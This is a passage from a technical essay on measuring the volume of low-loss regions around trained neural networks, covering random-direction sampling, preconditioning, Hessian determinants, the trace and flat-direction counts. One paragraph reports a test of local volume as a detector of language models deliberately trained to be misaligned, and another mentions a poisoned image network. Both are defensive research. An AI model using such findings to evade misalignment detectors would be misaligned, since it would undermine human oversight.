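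A comparison between two regions can also go wrong by chance. If one of the directions sampled around the smaller region happens to line up with a rare flat direction, that region will appear larger. Fan and colleagues checked for this by plotting the radii in all the sampled directions. For CIFAR-10 and modular arithmetic, the distributions clearly showed which of two networks had the larger region. For the swiss roll, the result was less clear, and the choice of threshold could reverse the order. Plotting the whole distribution is a sensible precaution, but it covers only the sampled directions, and the radius may be longer in others.

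A cap on the search distance can also determine the result. If even one line reaches the cap without crossing the threshold, r_max equals the cap, and the estimate is close to the volume of a ball whose radius the researcher chose.

### When the anchor is a saddle point

Training often stops at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The volume formula still holds there, because a star domain doesn't need a minimum at its anchor. But the radius no longer measures how quickly the loss rises around the network. If the loss were exactly quadratic, a downhill line would never reach a threshold above the starting loss, and its radius would be infinite. A real loss can't fall below zero, so the line may cross a deeper valley and reach the threshold on the far side. Downhill lines also tend to be the longest, and one among thousands can determine the estimate.

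In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) applied the method to such points. They trained small recurrent networks to reproduce the motion of physical systems, such as an oscillator with two stable states, and set the threshold 1% or 5% above the starting loss. They acknowledge that a saddle has no well-defined radius, but report that the average radius stabilized after about 3,000 directions. They suggest this is because most directions curve upward.

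Their own eigenvalue counts don't support this. For the loss measured on one of the oscillator's two states, the Hessian had on average about 103 positive, 311 zero and 90 negative eigenvalues. The sizes of the eigenvalues are a better explanation. The largest was about 364, and the most negative was about −0.002. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all 504 eigenvalues, with weights of about 1/504 each. The largest eigenvalue typically adds about 0.7 to this average, and the negative ones together subtract less than 0.001. The loss therefore rises at first along almost every random direction, even though most of the eigenvalues are zero or negative.

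A stable average radius is also weak evidence about the volume, which depends on the average of r^n and therefore on the longest radii. Göring and colleagues instead averaged n log r, which gives a lower bound on the log-volume. For the ellipse, this bound corresponds to an area of 5.59, compared with the true area of 6.28, and in high dimensions the gap can be very large. The bound is far less sensitive to a few extreme directions, but it reflects the typical radius more than the volume.

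The KL neighbourhood avoids the saddle problem, because the divergence is never lower than at the anchor and so no direction leads downhill.

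## Why random directions miss most of the volume

The random-direction method depends on finding the longest radii, but in a high-dimensional space a random direction almost never lies along one. This results from concentration of measure, which means that any smoothly varying quantity has almost the same value nearly everywhere on a high-dimensional sphere.

### Random directions are nearly all alike

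The squares of a unit vector's n components add up to 1, so each square is 1/n on average. With 10,000 parameters, a typical component of a random direction is about 0.01, so the direction is nearly perpendicular to any given axis, at roughly 89.4 degrees.

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, prove that in three or more dimensions such a function differs from its mean by t or more on at most a share

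e^(−nt²/2)

of the unit sphere. The component along a chosen axis is a function of this kind, with a mean of zero. In 10,000 dimensions, at most about 2 × 10^−22 of all directions have a component of 0.1 or more along that axis.

Because of concentration, most random directions give nearly the same radius r, so a handful might be enough to estimate the average radius of a region in n dimensions. They can still miss most of its volume, which depends on the average of r^n, because an extremely rare long radius can outweigh all the typical ones in that average.

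### Harmonic and geometric means

An ellipsoid shows how large the error is, because its true volume is known. If its semi-axes are a₁ to a_n, the radius in direction u satisfies

1/r(u)² = Σ u_i² / a_i²

Each u_i² is 1/n on average, so the right-hand side has an average of (1/n) Σ 1/a_i². Unless a few very short axes supply most of the sum, concentration keeps it close to that average in almost every direction. A typical r² is then close to

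H = n / Σ (1/a_i²)

which is the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes. The volume depends on their geometric mean instead:

V = ω_n · a₁a₂⋯a_n = ω_n · G^(n/2), where G = (a₁²a₂²⋯a_n²)^(1/n)

A typical direction gives an estimate of ω_n · H^(n/2), which is too low by a factor of (G/H)^(n/2). The harmonic mean H is smaller than the geometric mean G unless all the semi-axes are equal.

For the ellipse with semi-axes 2 and 1, H is 1.6 and G is 2. H gives an area of 5.03, the median estimate in the previous section, and G gives the true area, 6.28. That estimate is 20% too low, and the factor by which a typical estimate falls short grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a million dimensions, with half the semi-axes 2 and half 1, a typical estimate is 48,455 orders of magnitude too low.

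The harmonic mean gives most weight to the short axes. A random line moves along all the axes at once, so it leaves the ellipsoid once it has gone too far along the short ones, however much room remains along the others. If the loss is quadratic, a_i² = 2ε/λ_i, and H depends only on the average curvature, which is the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues λ_i) divided by n. The volume depends instead on the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues.

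*Hessian and Basin volume* objects that, with so few samples, the estimate from Huang and colleagues' method in practice follows something close to the trace. In the post's simulations, the flaw remained at very large n, even after a correction that made all the radii finite.

### An example in 10,000 dimensions

Take an ellipsoid with 5,000 semi-axes of length 1 and 5,000 of length 10. Its volume is 10^5,000 times that of the unit ball. Let w be the share of a direction's squared length that lies along the long axes. Then

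1/r² = (1 − w) + w/100 = 1 − 0.99w

For random directions, w averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of only about 0.007. At w = 0.5, r² is about 1.98 and r is about 1.41. The volume estimate from a typical sample is therefore 1.98^5,000 ≈ 10^1,483 unit balls, which is 3,517 orders of magnitude too low.

We can see where the volume is by shrinking the long axes by a factor of ten, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball. A random point in this ball has about half of its squared length along each group of axes. Stretching the ball back multiplies the half along the long axes by 100, so w becomes 100/101, or about 0.99. This is 69 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

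| | Typical direction | Direction that carries the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length along the long axes, w | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Radius, r | 1.41 | 7.11 |
| Estimate from one such direction, in unit balls | 10^1,483 | 10^8,517 |
| Probability of drawing one | nearly 1 | about 10^−3,517 |
| Contribution to the average | 10^1,483 | 10^5,000 |

The estimator is still unbiased because directions with a probability of about 10^−3,517 give overestimates of about 3,517 orders of magnitude, but nobody will ever draw one.

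The theorem of Aubrun and colleagues shows this without an exact calculation. In this ellipsoid, 1/r is a 1-Lipschitz function because the shortest semi-axis is 1. Its value is about 0.71 in a typical direction and 0.14 in a direction that contributes most of the volume. The theorem limits the share of directions that far from the mean to about 10^−705, which is too small for any feasible number of random samples to find one.

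The estimate also hardly responds to changes in the long axes. If their length were 100 instead of 10, the volume would grow by 5,000 orders of magnitude, but a typical estimate would grow by only about 21.

### More directions do not close the gap

With 3,000 directions, the combined estimate of this ellipsoid's volume would typically be around 10^1,590 unit balls. A million directions would raise it to around 10^1,630. Even with 10^80 directions, about one for every atom in the observable universe, the estimate would be more than 2,900 orders of magnitude too low.

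The number of directions needed follows from a general result about importance sampling, which estimates an average under one probability distribution with samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions the required number of samples is about

exp(D(ν‖μ))

where μ is the distribution that supplies the samples, ν is the target distribution and D is the KL divergence. Here μ is the uniform distribution over directions, and ν is the distribution of directions toward points drawn uniformly from the region. In the example D is about 8,097 nats, so the method needs about 10^3,517 directions.

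This threshold is fairly sharp. The relevant weight is r^n divided by its average over all directions, and it varies by about 30 orders of magnitude either way among the directions that account for the volume. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show that the estimate converges to the true value as the problem grows exactly when the weight of a draw from the target distribution, divided by the number of samples, tends to zero. For the ellipsoid, the number of directions would have to exceed 10^3,517 by well over 30 orders of magnitude.

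The scatter of the samples gives little warning of the problem. Write λ_i for 1/a_i², which is proportional to the curvature. The variance of the natural logarithm of a single sample is then approximately

n² / (2(n + 2)) · Var(λ) / mean(λ)²

Scherlis and Belrose derive this in an appendix, although their printed formula has n³ where the preceding steps give n². In the example, the standard deviation is about 69 nats, or 30 orders of magnitude. The error of 3,517 orders of magnitude is more than 100 times as large.

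If the relative spread of the curvatures, Var(λ)/mean(λ)², stays the same as n grows, the variance grows in proportion to n. If a few eigenvalues supply most of the trace, this ratio is of order n, so the variance grows as n². Concentration is also weaker in that case. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) states the theorem for functions whose values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them, and the likely deviations grow with L. For an ellipsoid's 1/r, L is one divided by the shortest semi-axis, so a few very short axes can make the samples scatter widely.

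Real networks seem closer to this second case. Scherlis and Belrose report that their samples vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. They argue that such outlying axes make the underestimate worse, because even more of the average depends on rare directions.

Correcting the estimate for the spread of the samples still leaves it far too low. If the logarithms of the samples were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the true volume would be σ²/2 above their mean. In the example, this correction would add about 1,043 orders of magnitude, less than a third of what is missing. The normal approximation describes typical samples well but fails for the rare ones that account for most of the volume.

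Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the sample variance is an unreliable test of convergence in general. For any tolerance, there is a number of samples, the same for every problem, within which the estimated variance will probably fall below that tolerance, but some problems need far more samples to converge.

They suggest looking instead at the largest weight as a share of the sum of all the weights. This share, averaged over repeated runs, should be small, for example below 1%. A small share is necessary for convergence, though they construct a case in which the share is small long before the estimate converges. By this test, the random-direction estimates for neural networks haven't converged, because a single direction usually supplies almost the entire sum.

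### Tilting the directions toward the long axes

If uniform directions miss the long axes, the obvious remedy is to sample those axes more often and correct for having done so. Scherlis and Belrose do this with a preconditioner, a positive-definite matrix P with determinant 1. They draw a uniform unit vector u_i as before, compute v_i = Pu_i, and measure the radius along v̂_i = v_i/|v_i|. The estimate becomes

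V ≈ ω_n · (1/k) Σ r(v̂_i)^n / |v_i|^n

where k is again the number of directions. Dividing by |v_i|^n is the importance correction, which stops the more frequent long directions from inflating the result.

The formula amounts to a change of coordinates. Applying the inverse of P to the region gives a new region whose radius along u_i is r(v̂_i)/|v_i|. Because P has determinant 1, the two regions have the same volume, so the estimator remains unbiased. A good preconditioner makes the new region nearly spherical, so every direction gives nearly the same estimate.

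In the 10,000-dimensional example, the ideal P multiplies the long axes by √10 and the short ones by 1/√10. The ratio of these factors is 10, the same as the ratio of the ellipsoid's axes, and the determinant of P is 1. In the new coordinates the ellipsoid is a ball of radius √10, so a single direction gives the exact volume, (√10)^10,000 = 10^5,000 times that of the unit ball.

If the ratio in P is 5 instead of 10, the new region is still twice as long along half of its axes. A typical estimate is then 10^4,515, which is 485 orders of magnitude too low. That error is about a seventh of the error without preconditioning. A ratio of 20 is just as inaccurate as a ratio of 5. With a ratio of 100, the error is 3,517 orders of magnitude, the same as with no preconditioner, because the axes that were ten times as long as the others are now a tenth as long. The preconditioner therefore has to match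 the region's shape closely.

### Choosing a preconditioner

For a quadratic cost, the semi-axes are proportional to 1/√λ, so the ideal preconditioner is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian:

P ∝ H^(−1/2) = U D^(−1/2) Uᵀ

In this formula, H is the Hessian, the columns of U are its eigenvectors, and D is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. In practice, some eigenvalues are at or near zero, and some may be negative. Scherlis and Belrose therefore replace 1/√λ with 1/(√|λ| + c) for each eigenvalue λ, where c is a small positive constant that limits how far P stretches the flattest directions. They then rescale P so that its determinant is 1.

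The full Hessian is practical only for very small networks. For a network with 3.4 million parameters, it has more than 10^13 entries, which would take up about 46 terabytes at four bytes each. The diagonal has only one entry per parameter, but computing it exactly takes as much work as computing the whole matrix, so Scherlis and Belrose approximate it with HesScale. *HesScale* (2022), which introduced the method, compared it with other approximations by total absolute difference from the exact diagonal, and HesScale had the smallest error. *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same ranking.

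For larger networks, the optimizer may already store the necessary curvature information. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, called the second moment. Parameters with large squared gradients tend to have high curvature, so the second moment can stand in for the Hessian's diagonal without extra computation.

A diagonal preconditioner can only stretch the space along individual parameters. For the loss ½(uv − 1)² from earlier sections, both diagonal entries of the Hessian at (1, 1) are 1, so a diagonal preconditioner changes nothing. But the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the region is much longer in the direction in which u increases as v decreases. A preconditioner based on the full Hessian would account for this, so it seems the better choice.

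### Why a larger estimate is a better one

Markov's inequality, the limit on overestimates from the previous section, lets researchers rank preconditioners on a real network without knowing the true volume. It still holds with a preconditioner because the estimator remains unbiased, so the probability of overestimating the volume by m or more orders of magnitude is at most 10^−m.

Underestimates have no such limit, as the ellipsoid shows. The estimate can exceed the true volume by a few dozen orders of magnitude, but this hardly matters when samples vary by thousands of orders of magnitude, so in practice the estimate is a lower bound.

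If two preconditioners give different answers for the same region, the larger answer is almost certainly closer to the truth. The constant c can be tuned the same way, by keeping the value that gives the largest estimate. Trying 100 settings and keeping the largest estimate makes an overestimate of a given size at most 100 times more likely. The plain estimate missed at least the amount by which a preconditioned estimate exceeds it.

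The limit doesn't cover numerical errors, and preconditioning adds a new source of them. If rounding makes the determinant of P too small or too large, the estimate is wrong by the same factor. With a million parameters, errors of 0.01% in each axis, all too large or all too small, would shift the estimate by 43 orders of magnitude.

### Tests on three networks

Scherlis and Belrose compared these preconditioners on the digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, using 3,000 directions for each. The Hessian's diagonal, HesScale and Adam's second moment gave very similar estimates, all much larger than the estimate from uniform directions. Adam's first moment gave an estimate between the uniform one and those three. The best value of c was 0.1 for the full Hessian, 0.01 for the exact diagonal and HesScale, and 0.001 for both versions of Adam.

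The full Hessian hardly helped, which surprised them. They suggest that the cause is a form of overfitting, in which the locally flattest directions are slightly misaligned with the region's longest directions. But they cannot explain why stretching only along individual parameters helps so much.

If the KL neighbourhood were an exact ellipsoid centred on the anchor, the full Hessian would give the correct volume from a single direction. Its failure is therefore good evidence that the neighbourhood is not close to the ellipsoid implied by the curvature at the anchor, even for a network this small. The overstretching in the 10,000-dimensional example may be part of the reason. An eigenvalue near zero implies a very long axis, but the neighbourhood may end much sooner because the KL divergence rises faster further out.

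The tests on the two larger networks, the image network ConvNeXt Atto (3.4 million parameters) and the language model Pythia 31M, used only Adam's second moment as a preconditioner, with 1,000 directions. In both cases the estimates rose clearly and the samples scattered less. The new estimates were several standard deviations above most of the plain samples, so drawing more uniform directions would probably never have matched them. The one exception was the outlier that determined the plain estimate for the normally trained ConvNeXt, which came close to the bulk of the preconditioned samples.

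The comparison supports Scherlis and Belrose's statement that earlier methods underestimate volumes by millions of orders of magnitude. But they say that preconditioning does not eliminate the error and that it is unclear how far the estimates remain from the true volume. For Pythia 31M, they estimate a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that a network drawn from the initialization measure, which weights volume by a Gaussian, falls in the model's KL neighbourhood. This figure is best read as a lower limit, and the real probability could be vastly greater.

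The preconditioner also works less well for large neighbourhoods. On Pythia it began to fail at KL thresholds of about 10 nats, though a larger c partly compensated. It failed at lower thresholds on ConvNeXt.

Over most of the smaller thresholds, the estimated volume grew roughly as the threshold to the power n/2. A purely quadratic cost would produce this pattern, since each width would grow as the square root of the threshold. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the estimator may be creating the pattern, in which case it would not show that the neighbourhoods are ellipsoids. With few samples, the longest directions barely affect the estimate, so the whole region appears quadratic if the steep directions are close to quadratic. The poor performance of the full Hessian makes their suspicion more plausible.

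### Comparing two lower bounds

The shortfall of a typical estimate depends on the shape of the region, through the ratio of the geometric mean to the harmonic mean. Most studies use volume estimates to compare networks, and the error cancels only if it is the same for both networks.

A 10,000-dimensional ball of radius 2 has a volume of 2^10,000 ≈ 10^3,010 unit balls, and the estimator gets this exactly right because every radius is 2. The 10,000-dimensional ellipsoid has a volume of 10^5,000 unit balls, but its typical estimate is 10^1,483. The ball is therefore about 1,990 orders of magnitude smaller than the ellipsoid, but the estimates typically make it about 1,527 orders of magnitude larger.

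Each estimate in this example is a valid lower bound, but their difference does not bound the difference between the true volumes, because either region could be larger than its estimate by an unknown amount. To show that one region is larger than another, researchers would need a lower bound on the first and an upper bound on the second, and random directions provide only lower bounds.

Fan and colleagues defend relative comparisons by arguing that numerical problems don't matter if the volumes differ by more than the errors, which appears to be true of the minima they measured. They checked the sampled radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that random perturbations went further around networks trained on little data than any did around networks trained on the full dataset. But the ball and the ellipsoid would pass the same test. Every sampled radius of the ball is 2, and practically every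 sampled radius of the ellipsoid is close to 1.41, so the test would wrongly suggest that the ball has the larger volume.

Such a comparison does establish a difference in typical radius, and so roughly in average curvature. This difference carries over to volume if the two regions have similar shapes. For example, if one ellipsoid is a copy of another with every axis 1% longer, the estimates differ by the correct amount, however inaccurate both are. Networks with the same architecture and similar training may have neighbourhoods similar enough in shape for the ranking to be right. But these studies compare networks that were trained differently, and their neighbourhoods may also differ in shape.

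Preconditioning changes how much of each region the estimator misses, so it can partly check whether a ranking of volumes is reliable. With and without preconditioning, the estimates for Pythia followed parallel trends through training, and the poisoned ConvNeXt had a smaller estimated volume than the normal one. A ranking is clearly unreliable if a better preconditioner reverses it. If the ranking stays the same, it is more credible, but an even better preconditioner might still reverse it.

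The same limitation applies to negative results. EleutherAI tested whether local volume could separate ordinary language models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned, using 25 random directions per measurement. On average, changing the weights affected the misaligned models' behaviour slightly less, but the measure separated the two groups poorly. In a second test, treating inputs with small local volumes as anomalous did worse than chance. These tests are fair evidence that the estimates are not useful detectors, but they are weak evidence about whether the true volumes differ, because so few directions mostly measure the typical radius.

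## Estimating volume from curvature and by counting flat directions

With a feasible number of samples, sampling random directions mostly measures the average curvature around a network. The full list of curvatures contains much more information, and determines the volume if the loss is exactly quadratic. Estimates based on curvature don't depend on a lucky sample, but they are only accurate if the second derivatives describe the region well.

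### The determinant formula

Along a principal direction with curvature λ_i, a quadratic loss rises by ε at a distance of √(2ε/λ_i) from the minimum. If every curvature is positive, the region in which the loss is less than ε above the minimum is an ellipsoid with these distances as its semi-axes. Multiplying them together, and then by the volume ω_n of the unit ball, gives

V = ω_n · Π √(2ε/λ_i) = ω_n (2ε)^(n/2) / √det H

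Here det H is the determinant of the Hessian, the product of its eigenvalues. For the double well at x = 1, with a curvature of 8 and a threshold of 0.01, the formula gives 2 · √0.02 / √8 = 0.100, the same width as before.

Two networks with the same number of parameters and the same threshold differ only in the determinant:

log V = constant − ½ Σ log λ_i

The log volume depends on the logarithm of each curvature. Lowering a curvature from 100 to 1 makes the region ten times as wide in that direction, and so does lowering one from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. The nearly flat directions therefore affect the volume as much as the steep ones do.

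### Zero and negative eigenvalues

A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the volume infinite. *Hessian and Basin volume*, a post by Vivek Hebbar, notes that deep networks practically never have only positive eigenvalues.

Sometimes the volume really is infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found that several pixels are never used in the held-out images for their digit classifier, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the measured behaviour. In other cases, the infinity comes from the quadratic approximation. For example, the loss ½(uv − 1)² at distance t from (1, 1) along the flat direction is t⁴/8, which reaches a threshold of 0.01 at a distance of 0.53.

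Hebbar repairs the formula by adding a constant to every eigenvalue:

V = ω_n (2ε)^(n/2) / √det(H + (α + c)I), where c = k/σ²

I is the identity matrix, and α is the strength of weight decay, treated as a penalty of ½α‖θ‖². The second derivative of this penalty is α in every direction, so the loss that training minimizes actually has this extra curvature. The other term, c, represents the initialization, where σ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and k is a constant of about 1. Volume much further away than σ hardly overlaps with the starting distribution, so it matters little for training.

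With k = 1 and no weight decay, the initialization term gives a flat direction a semi-axis of σ√(2ε). This is a weakness, because the semi-axis shrinks as the threshold ε falls, although the spread of the initial distribution doesn't depend on ε. A term of 2ε/σ² would keep the semi-axis at σ. Hebbar calls the formula a relatively simple approximation and has not worked out the best value of k.

A commenter on the post suggested leaving out the zero eigenvalues and multiplying only the others. Hebbar replied that this effectively gives every flat direction a width of 1, regardless of the weights' natural scale. If the natural width is 0.02, for example, and one network has 1,000 more flat directions than another, the shortcut inflates the first network's volume relative to the second's by about 1,700 orders of magnitude.

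Negative eigenvalues are harder to correct, because the added constant has to exceed the absolute value of the most negative one. They are common, since training often stops at a saddle point. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural networks* (2021), researchers typically use only some of the positive eigenvalues. The result measures flatness, but it is no longer the volume of a region.

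### Estimating the determinant without the full matrix

The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, but multiplying it by a vector v is feasible. The product is approximately

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ − hv)] / 2h

for a small step h, so it costs about as much as two gradients. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the distribution of the eigenvalues from such products alone. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explains the method for machine-learning researchers. In outline:

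1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply it by H, remove the parts of the result that lie along the previous vectors, rescale it, and repeat for m steps. The numbers from these steps form a small m × m matrix.
3. Compute the small matrix's eigenvalues t_j. The squared first component of each eigenvector gives a weight w_j, which estimates the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues near t_j.
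4. Average Σ w_j log(t_j + α + c) over several random vectors and multiply by n. The result estimates the logarithm of the repaired determinant.

Ten random vectors with 100 steps each take about 2,000 gradient computations, which is practical for many networks. But the method then multiplies the average log₁₀ of the curvature by the number of parameters, so in a network with a million parameters, an error of 0.001 in that average changes the estimated volume by 500 orders of magnitude.

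The method is least precise near zero, where most of the eigenvalues usually are. Suppose a million directions have curvature 10⁻⁶ in one network and 10⁻⁵ in another. Under the original formula, their volumes differ by 500,000 orders of magnitude. After adding 0.01 to every eigenvalue, they differ by only about 195 orders of magnitude. Adding the constant makes the estimate stable, but the constant then determines most of the answer. Hebbar warns that the method works well only if the constant is much larger than the smallest difference in curvature that the quadrature can resolve.

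Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, ran the method on an open-weight OpenAI language model with 120 billion parameters. They found very large negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on the text they used. They were limited to ten steps, leaving at most ten values to represent 120 billion eigenvalues. They also lacked the memory to re-orthogonalize the vectors, so rounding errors could create spurious copies of eigenvalues. The resulting spectrum is enough to detect extreme curvatures but far too coarse for estimating a determinant.

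The measured spectrum also depends on the step size h. In a model with 160 million parameters, Granziol and Juarev saw isolated large eigenvalues for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. With steps of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

Treating each layer separately and ignoring curvature that links layers takes less computation. When Granziol and Juarev tested this on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the error averaged 94% of the size of the true product. For a Hessian without negative eigenvalues, ignoring the links can only raise the determinant, which makes the estimated volume too small. In the example ½(uv − 1)² at (1, 1), treating u and v separately gives a determinant of 1 instead of 0.

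### Why the trace is a poor substitute

The trace is much easier to estimate, because it is n times the average curvature along random directions, and a modest number of directions is usually enough. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) calls the trace the leading measure of flatness in current research. Some training methods, such as *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025), are designed to keep it small.

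But the trace can rank two regions in the wrong order. Suppose a network with 1,000 parameters has ten directions of curvature 1,000 and 990 directions of curvature 0.001. Its trace is about 10,001. A second network of the same size has curvature 1 in every direction, so its trace is 1,000. The second network appears ten times flatter by trace, but its ellipsoid is 1,470 orders of magnitude smaller.

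The trace fails here because it depends almost entirely on the steep directions. Halving a curvature of 1,000 lowers the trace by 500, while halving a curvature of 0.001 lowers it by only 0.0005, yet either change increases the volume by a factor of √2.

If all the eigenvalues are positive, the trace gives a lower bound on the ellipsoid's volume, but this bound is about as far off as a typical estimate from random directions. The bound fails at a saddle point. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) points out that positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel to give a trace of zero, which wrongly suggests a flat region.

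Another popular measure, sharpness, is the largest increase in the loss within a small neighbourhood. When the neighbourhood is very small, sharpness depends only on the largest eigenvalue, so it is an even poorer substitute for the determinant than the trace is.

### Counting flat directions

A simpler approach ignores the sizes of the curvatures and counts the flat directions. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, does this with the gradients of the network's outputs. For a network with one output and n parameters, each training example has a gradient, a vector of n numbers that describes how the output on that example changes with each parameter. A small change to the parameters at right angles to all these gradients leaves every training output unchanged to first order.

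Let r be the number of linearly independent gradients. At a solution, the manifold of solutions has at most n − r dimensions, and exactly n − r if r stays the same nearby. If the loss is squared error and the fit is perfect, the Hessian has rank r, so n − r of its eigenvalues are zero.

With d training examples, r is at most d. If r equals d, the manifold has the n − d dimensions from the earlier discussion of overparameterized networks. It can have more if some gradients are linearly dependent. A network with several outputs has a gradient for each output on each example, so the same data can impose more constraints.

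Hebbar argues that linear dependence usually arises when a network discards information. Suppose two training images produce identical activations in the third layer. The network processes them identically after that, so their gradients can differ only for earlier weights. This makes linear dependence much more likely. The two images also get the same output, so the network can fit both only if they have the same label. Such a solution ignores differences that don't matter for the training labels, which is a plausible reason for it to generalize.

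Inactive ReLU units are a simple source of free directions. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so if a unit with 100 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights is inactive on every training example, small changes to any of these 111 parameters don't affect the training outputs. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list other sources, including linear dependence between a layer's activations and ReLU units that are active on the same examples. Symmetries of the architecture add more free directions.

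If the threshold is low enough, the region with more free directions is always larger. Its width along a free direction doesn't depend on the threshold, while its width along a constrained direction is proportional to √ε. With r constrained directions,

V ≈ C · ε^(r/2)

where C depends on the curvatures and the widths of the free directions. Dividing the threshold by 100 divides the volume by 10^r. A region with fewer constrained directions shrinks more slowly, so it eventually overtakes any region with more of them, however small its C is.

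### How low the threshold has to be

The region with more flat directions may not overtake the other until the threshold ε is far lower than any researchers use. Suppose regions A and B are boxes in a 1,000-dimensional space. A has 400 constrained directions with curvature 100, and B has 500 with curvature 1. Measured outward from the minimum, each free side has length 1 and each constrained side has length √(2ε/λ), where λ is the curvature.

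| Threshold ε | Volume of A | Volume of B | Larger region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^−740 | 10^−425 | B, by 315 orders of magnitude |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10^−2,000 | 10^−2,000 | equal |
| 10⁻¹² | 10^−2,740 | 10^−2,925 | A, by 185 orders of magnitude |

A is larger than B only when the threshold is below 5 × 10⁻⁹, although counting free directions alone would rank A larger because it has 100 more. At 0.1 or 0.01, the thresholds that Huang and Fan and their colleagues used, B is larger by hundreds of orders of magnitude because its constrained directions are less steep.

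The crossover also depends on the assumed length of the free sides. If they have length 10 instead of 1, the crossover rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷. If c is constant, Hebbar's repaired formula cannot show a crossover, because changing the threshold multiplies every region's volume by the same factor.

In real networks there is often no clear gap between free and constrained directions. A direction with curvature 10⁻⁴ has a semi-axis of 14 at a threshold of 0.01, so if the weights can plausibly vary by only about 1, it is effectively free. At a threshold of 10⁻⁸ its semi-axis is 0.014, and it is clearly constrained. Shoham and colleagues avoid a sharp cutoff with the soft rank:

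Σ λ_i / (λ_i + α)

where α is the strength of weight decay. A direction counts as almost 1 if its curvature is far above α and almost 0 if it is far below. With α = 0.01, the two networks in the trace example have soft ranks of about 100 and 990. The soft rank therefore identifies the larger region correctly, although the trace does not. It is still a count, however, and it hardly distinguishes a curvature of 100 from one of 1 million.

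### What second derivatives miss

A zero eigenvalue means only that the second derivative along that direction is zero. The loss w⁴ has a zero second derivative at w = 0, so counting zero eigenvalues treats the direction as free. But the loss still rises, and the region below a threshold ε is 2ε^(1/4) wide, which is 0.63 for ε = 0.01 and 0.02 for ε = 10⁻⁸. The losses w⁶ and w⁸ give wider regions at these thresholds, but their Hessians at w = 0 are also zero, the same as for w⁴ and for a direction that is truly free.

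A small positive eigenvalue can be just as misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is a small constant. The quadratic term dominates only at thresholds well below about c⁴ (the paper prints c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴). With c = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.01, the Hessian implies that the region extends to |w| = 10, but it actually extends to about 0.32. The same error in each of 1,000 directions would overestimate the volume by about 1,500 orders of magnitude.

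The count also fails where two sets of solutions cross. The loss x²y² is zero along both the x-axis and the y-axis. At the origin, where they meet, every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has two flat directions. Counting both as free would give a low-loss area of 4 in the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, whatever the threshold. But the loss is positive wherever x and y are both nonzero, and the true area is about 0.22 at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ and 0.004 at 10⁻⁸.

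For very low thresholds, one law covers all these cases. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts it from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which studies models whose parameters can vary without changing the function. In its simplest form it is V ∝ ε^λ, where λ is now the local learning coefficient, not an eigenvalue, and measures how quickly the volume shrinks with the threshold. At some points, including the crossing above, the volume is also multiplied by a power of −log ε. If all n directions are quadratic, λ is n/2, and if r are quadratic and the rest are free, it is r/2. A quartic direction adds 1/4. Half the rank of the Hessian is therefore only a lower bound on λ, so a Hessian count can overstate the freedom around a solution but not understate it.

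The law applies only in the limit of low thresholds, so it doesn't avoid the problem in the box example, where λ is 200 for A and 250 for B. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the exponent at a chosen threshold instead, but they consider the choice of threshold an open problem.

### Why some proponents gave up on basin broadness

Some people who had hoped to explain generalization through broad basins later lost interest in the approach. In Hebbar's first tests, on networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the dimension of the solution manifold hardly predicted which solution training would find. Further experiments on very small datasets showed that more overparameterized networks were less likely to end at solutions with extra flat directions. He guessed that this was because less flat basins became more available. He later wrote that he no longer believed the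 exact form of his claim was relevant to practical networks. He thought a version based on low determinant instead of low rank might be salvageable, but he doubted its value.

The undated post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives a different reason. The Hessian of the loss combines the gradients of the network's outputs with derivatives of the loss function, which mainly reflect how far the outputs are from their targets. The post argues that only the output gradients tell us much about generalization, so studying them directly makes more sense. Their inner products form the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a weight change that affects the output on one example also affects the output on another. A volume reduces all of this to a single number. The post calls parts of its reasoning speculative.

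A commenter replied that the intuition about broad basins is broadly correct but needs heavy caveats, and that the learning coefficient should replace second derivatives. That seems fair given the Hessian's failures, but the learning coefficient is still a single number, so it also leaves out how the examples interact. It doesn't explain Hebbar's results either, since training may favour some solutions for reasons other than volume.

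## Monte Carlo sampling inside one basin

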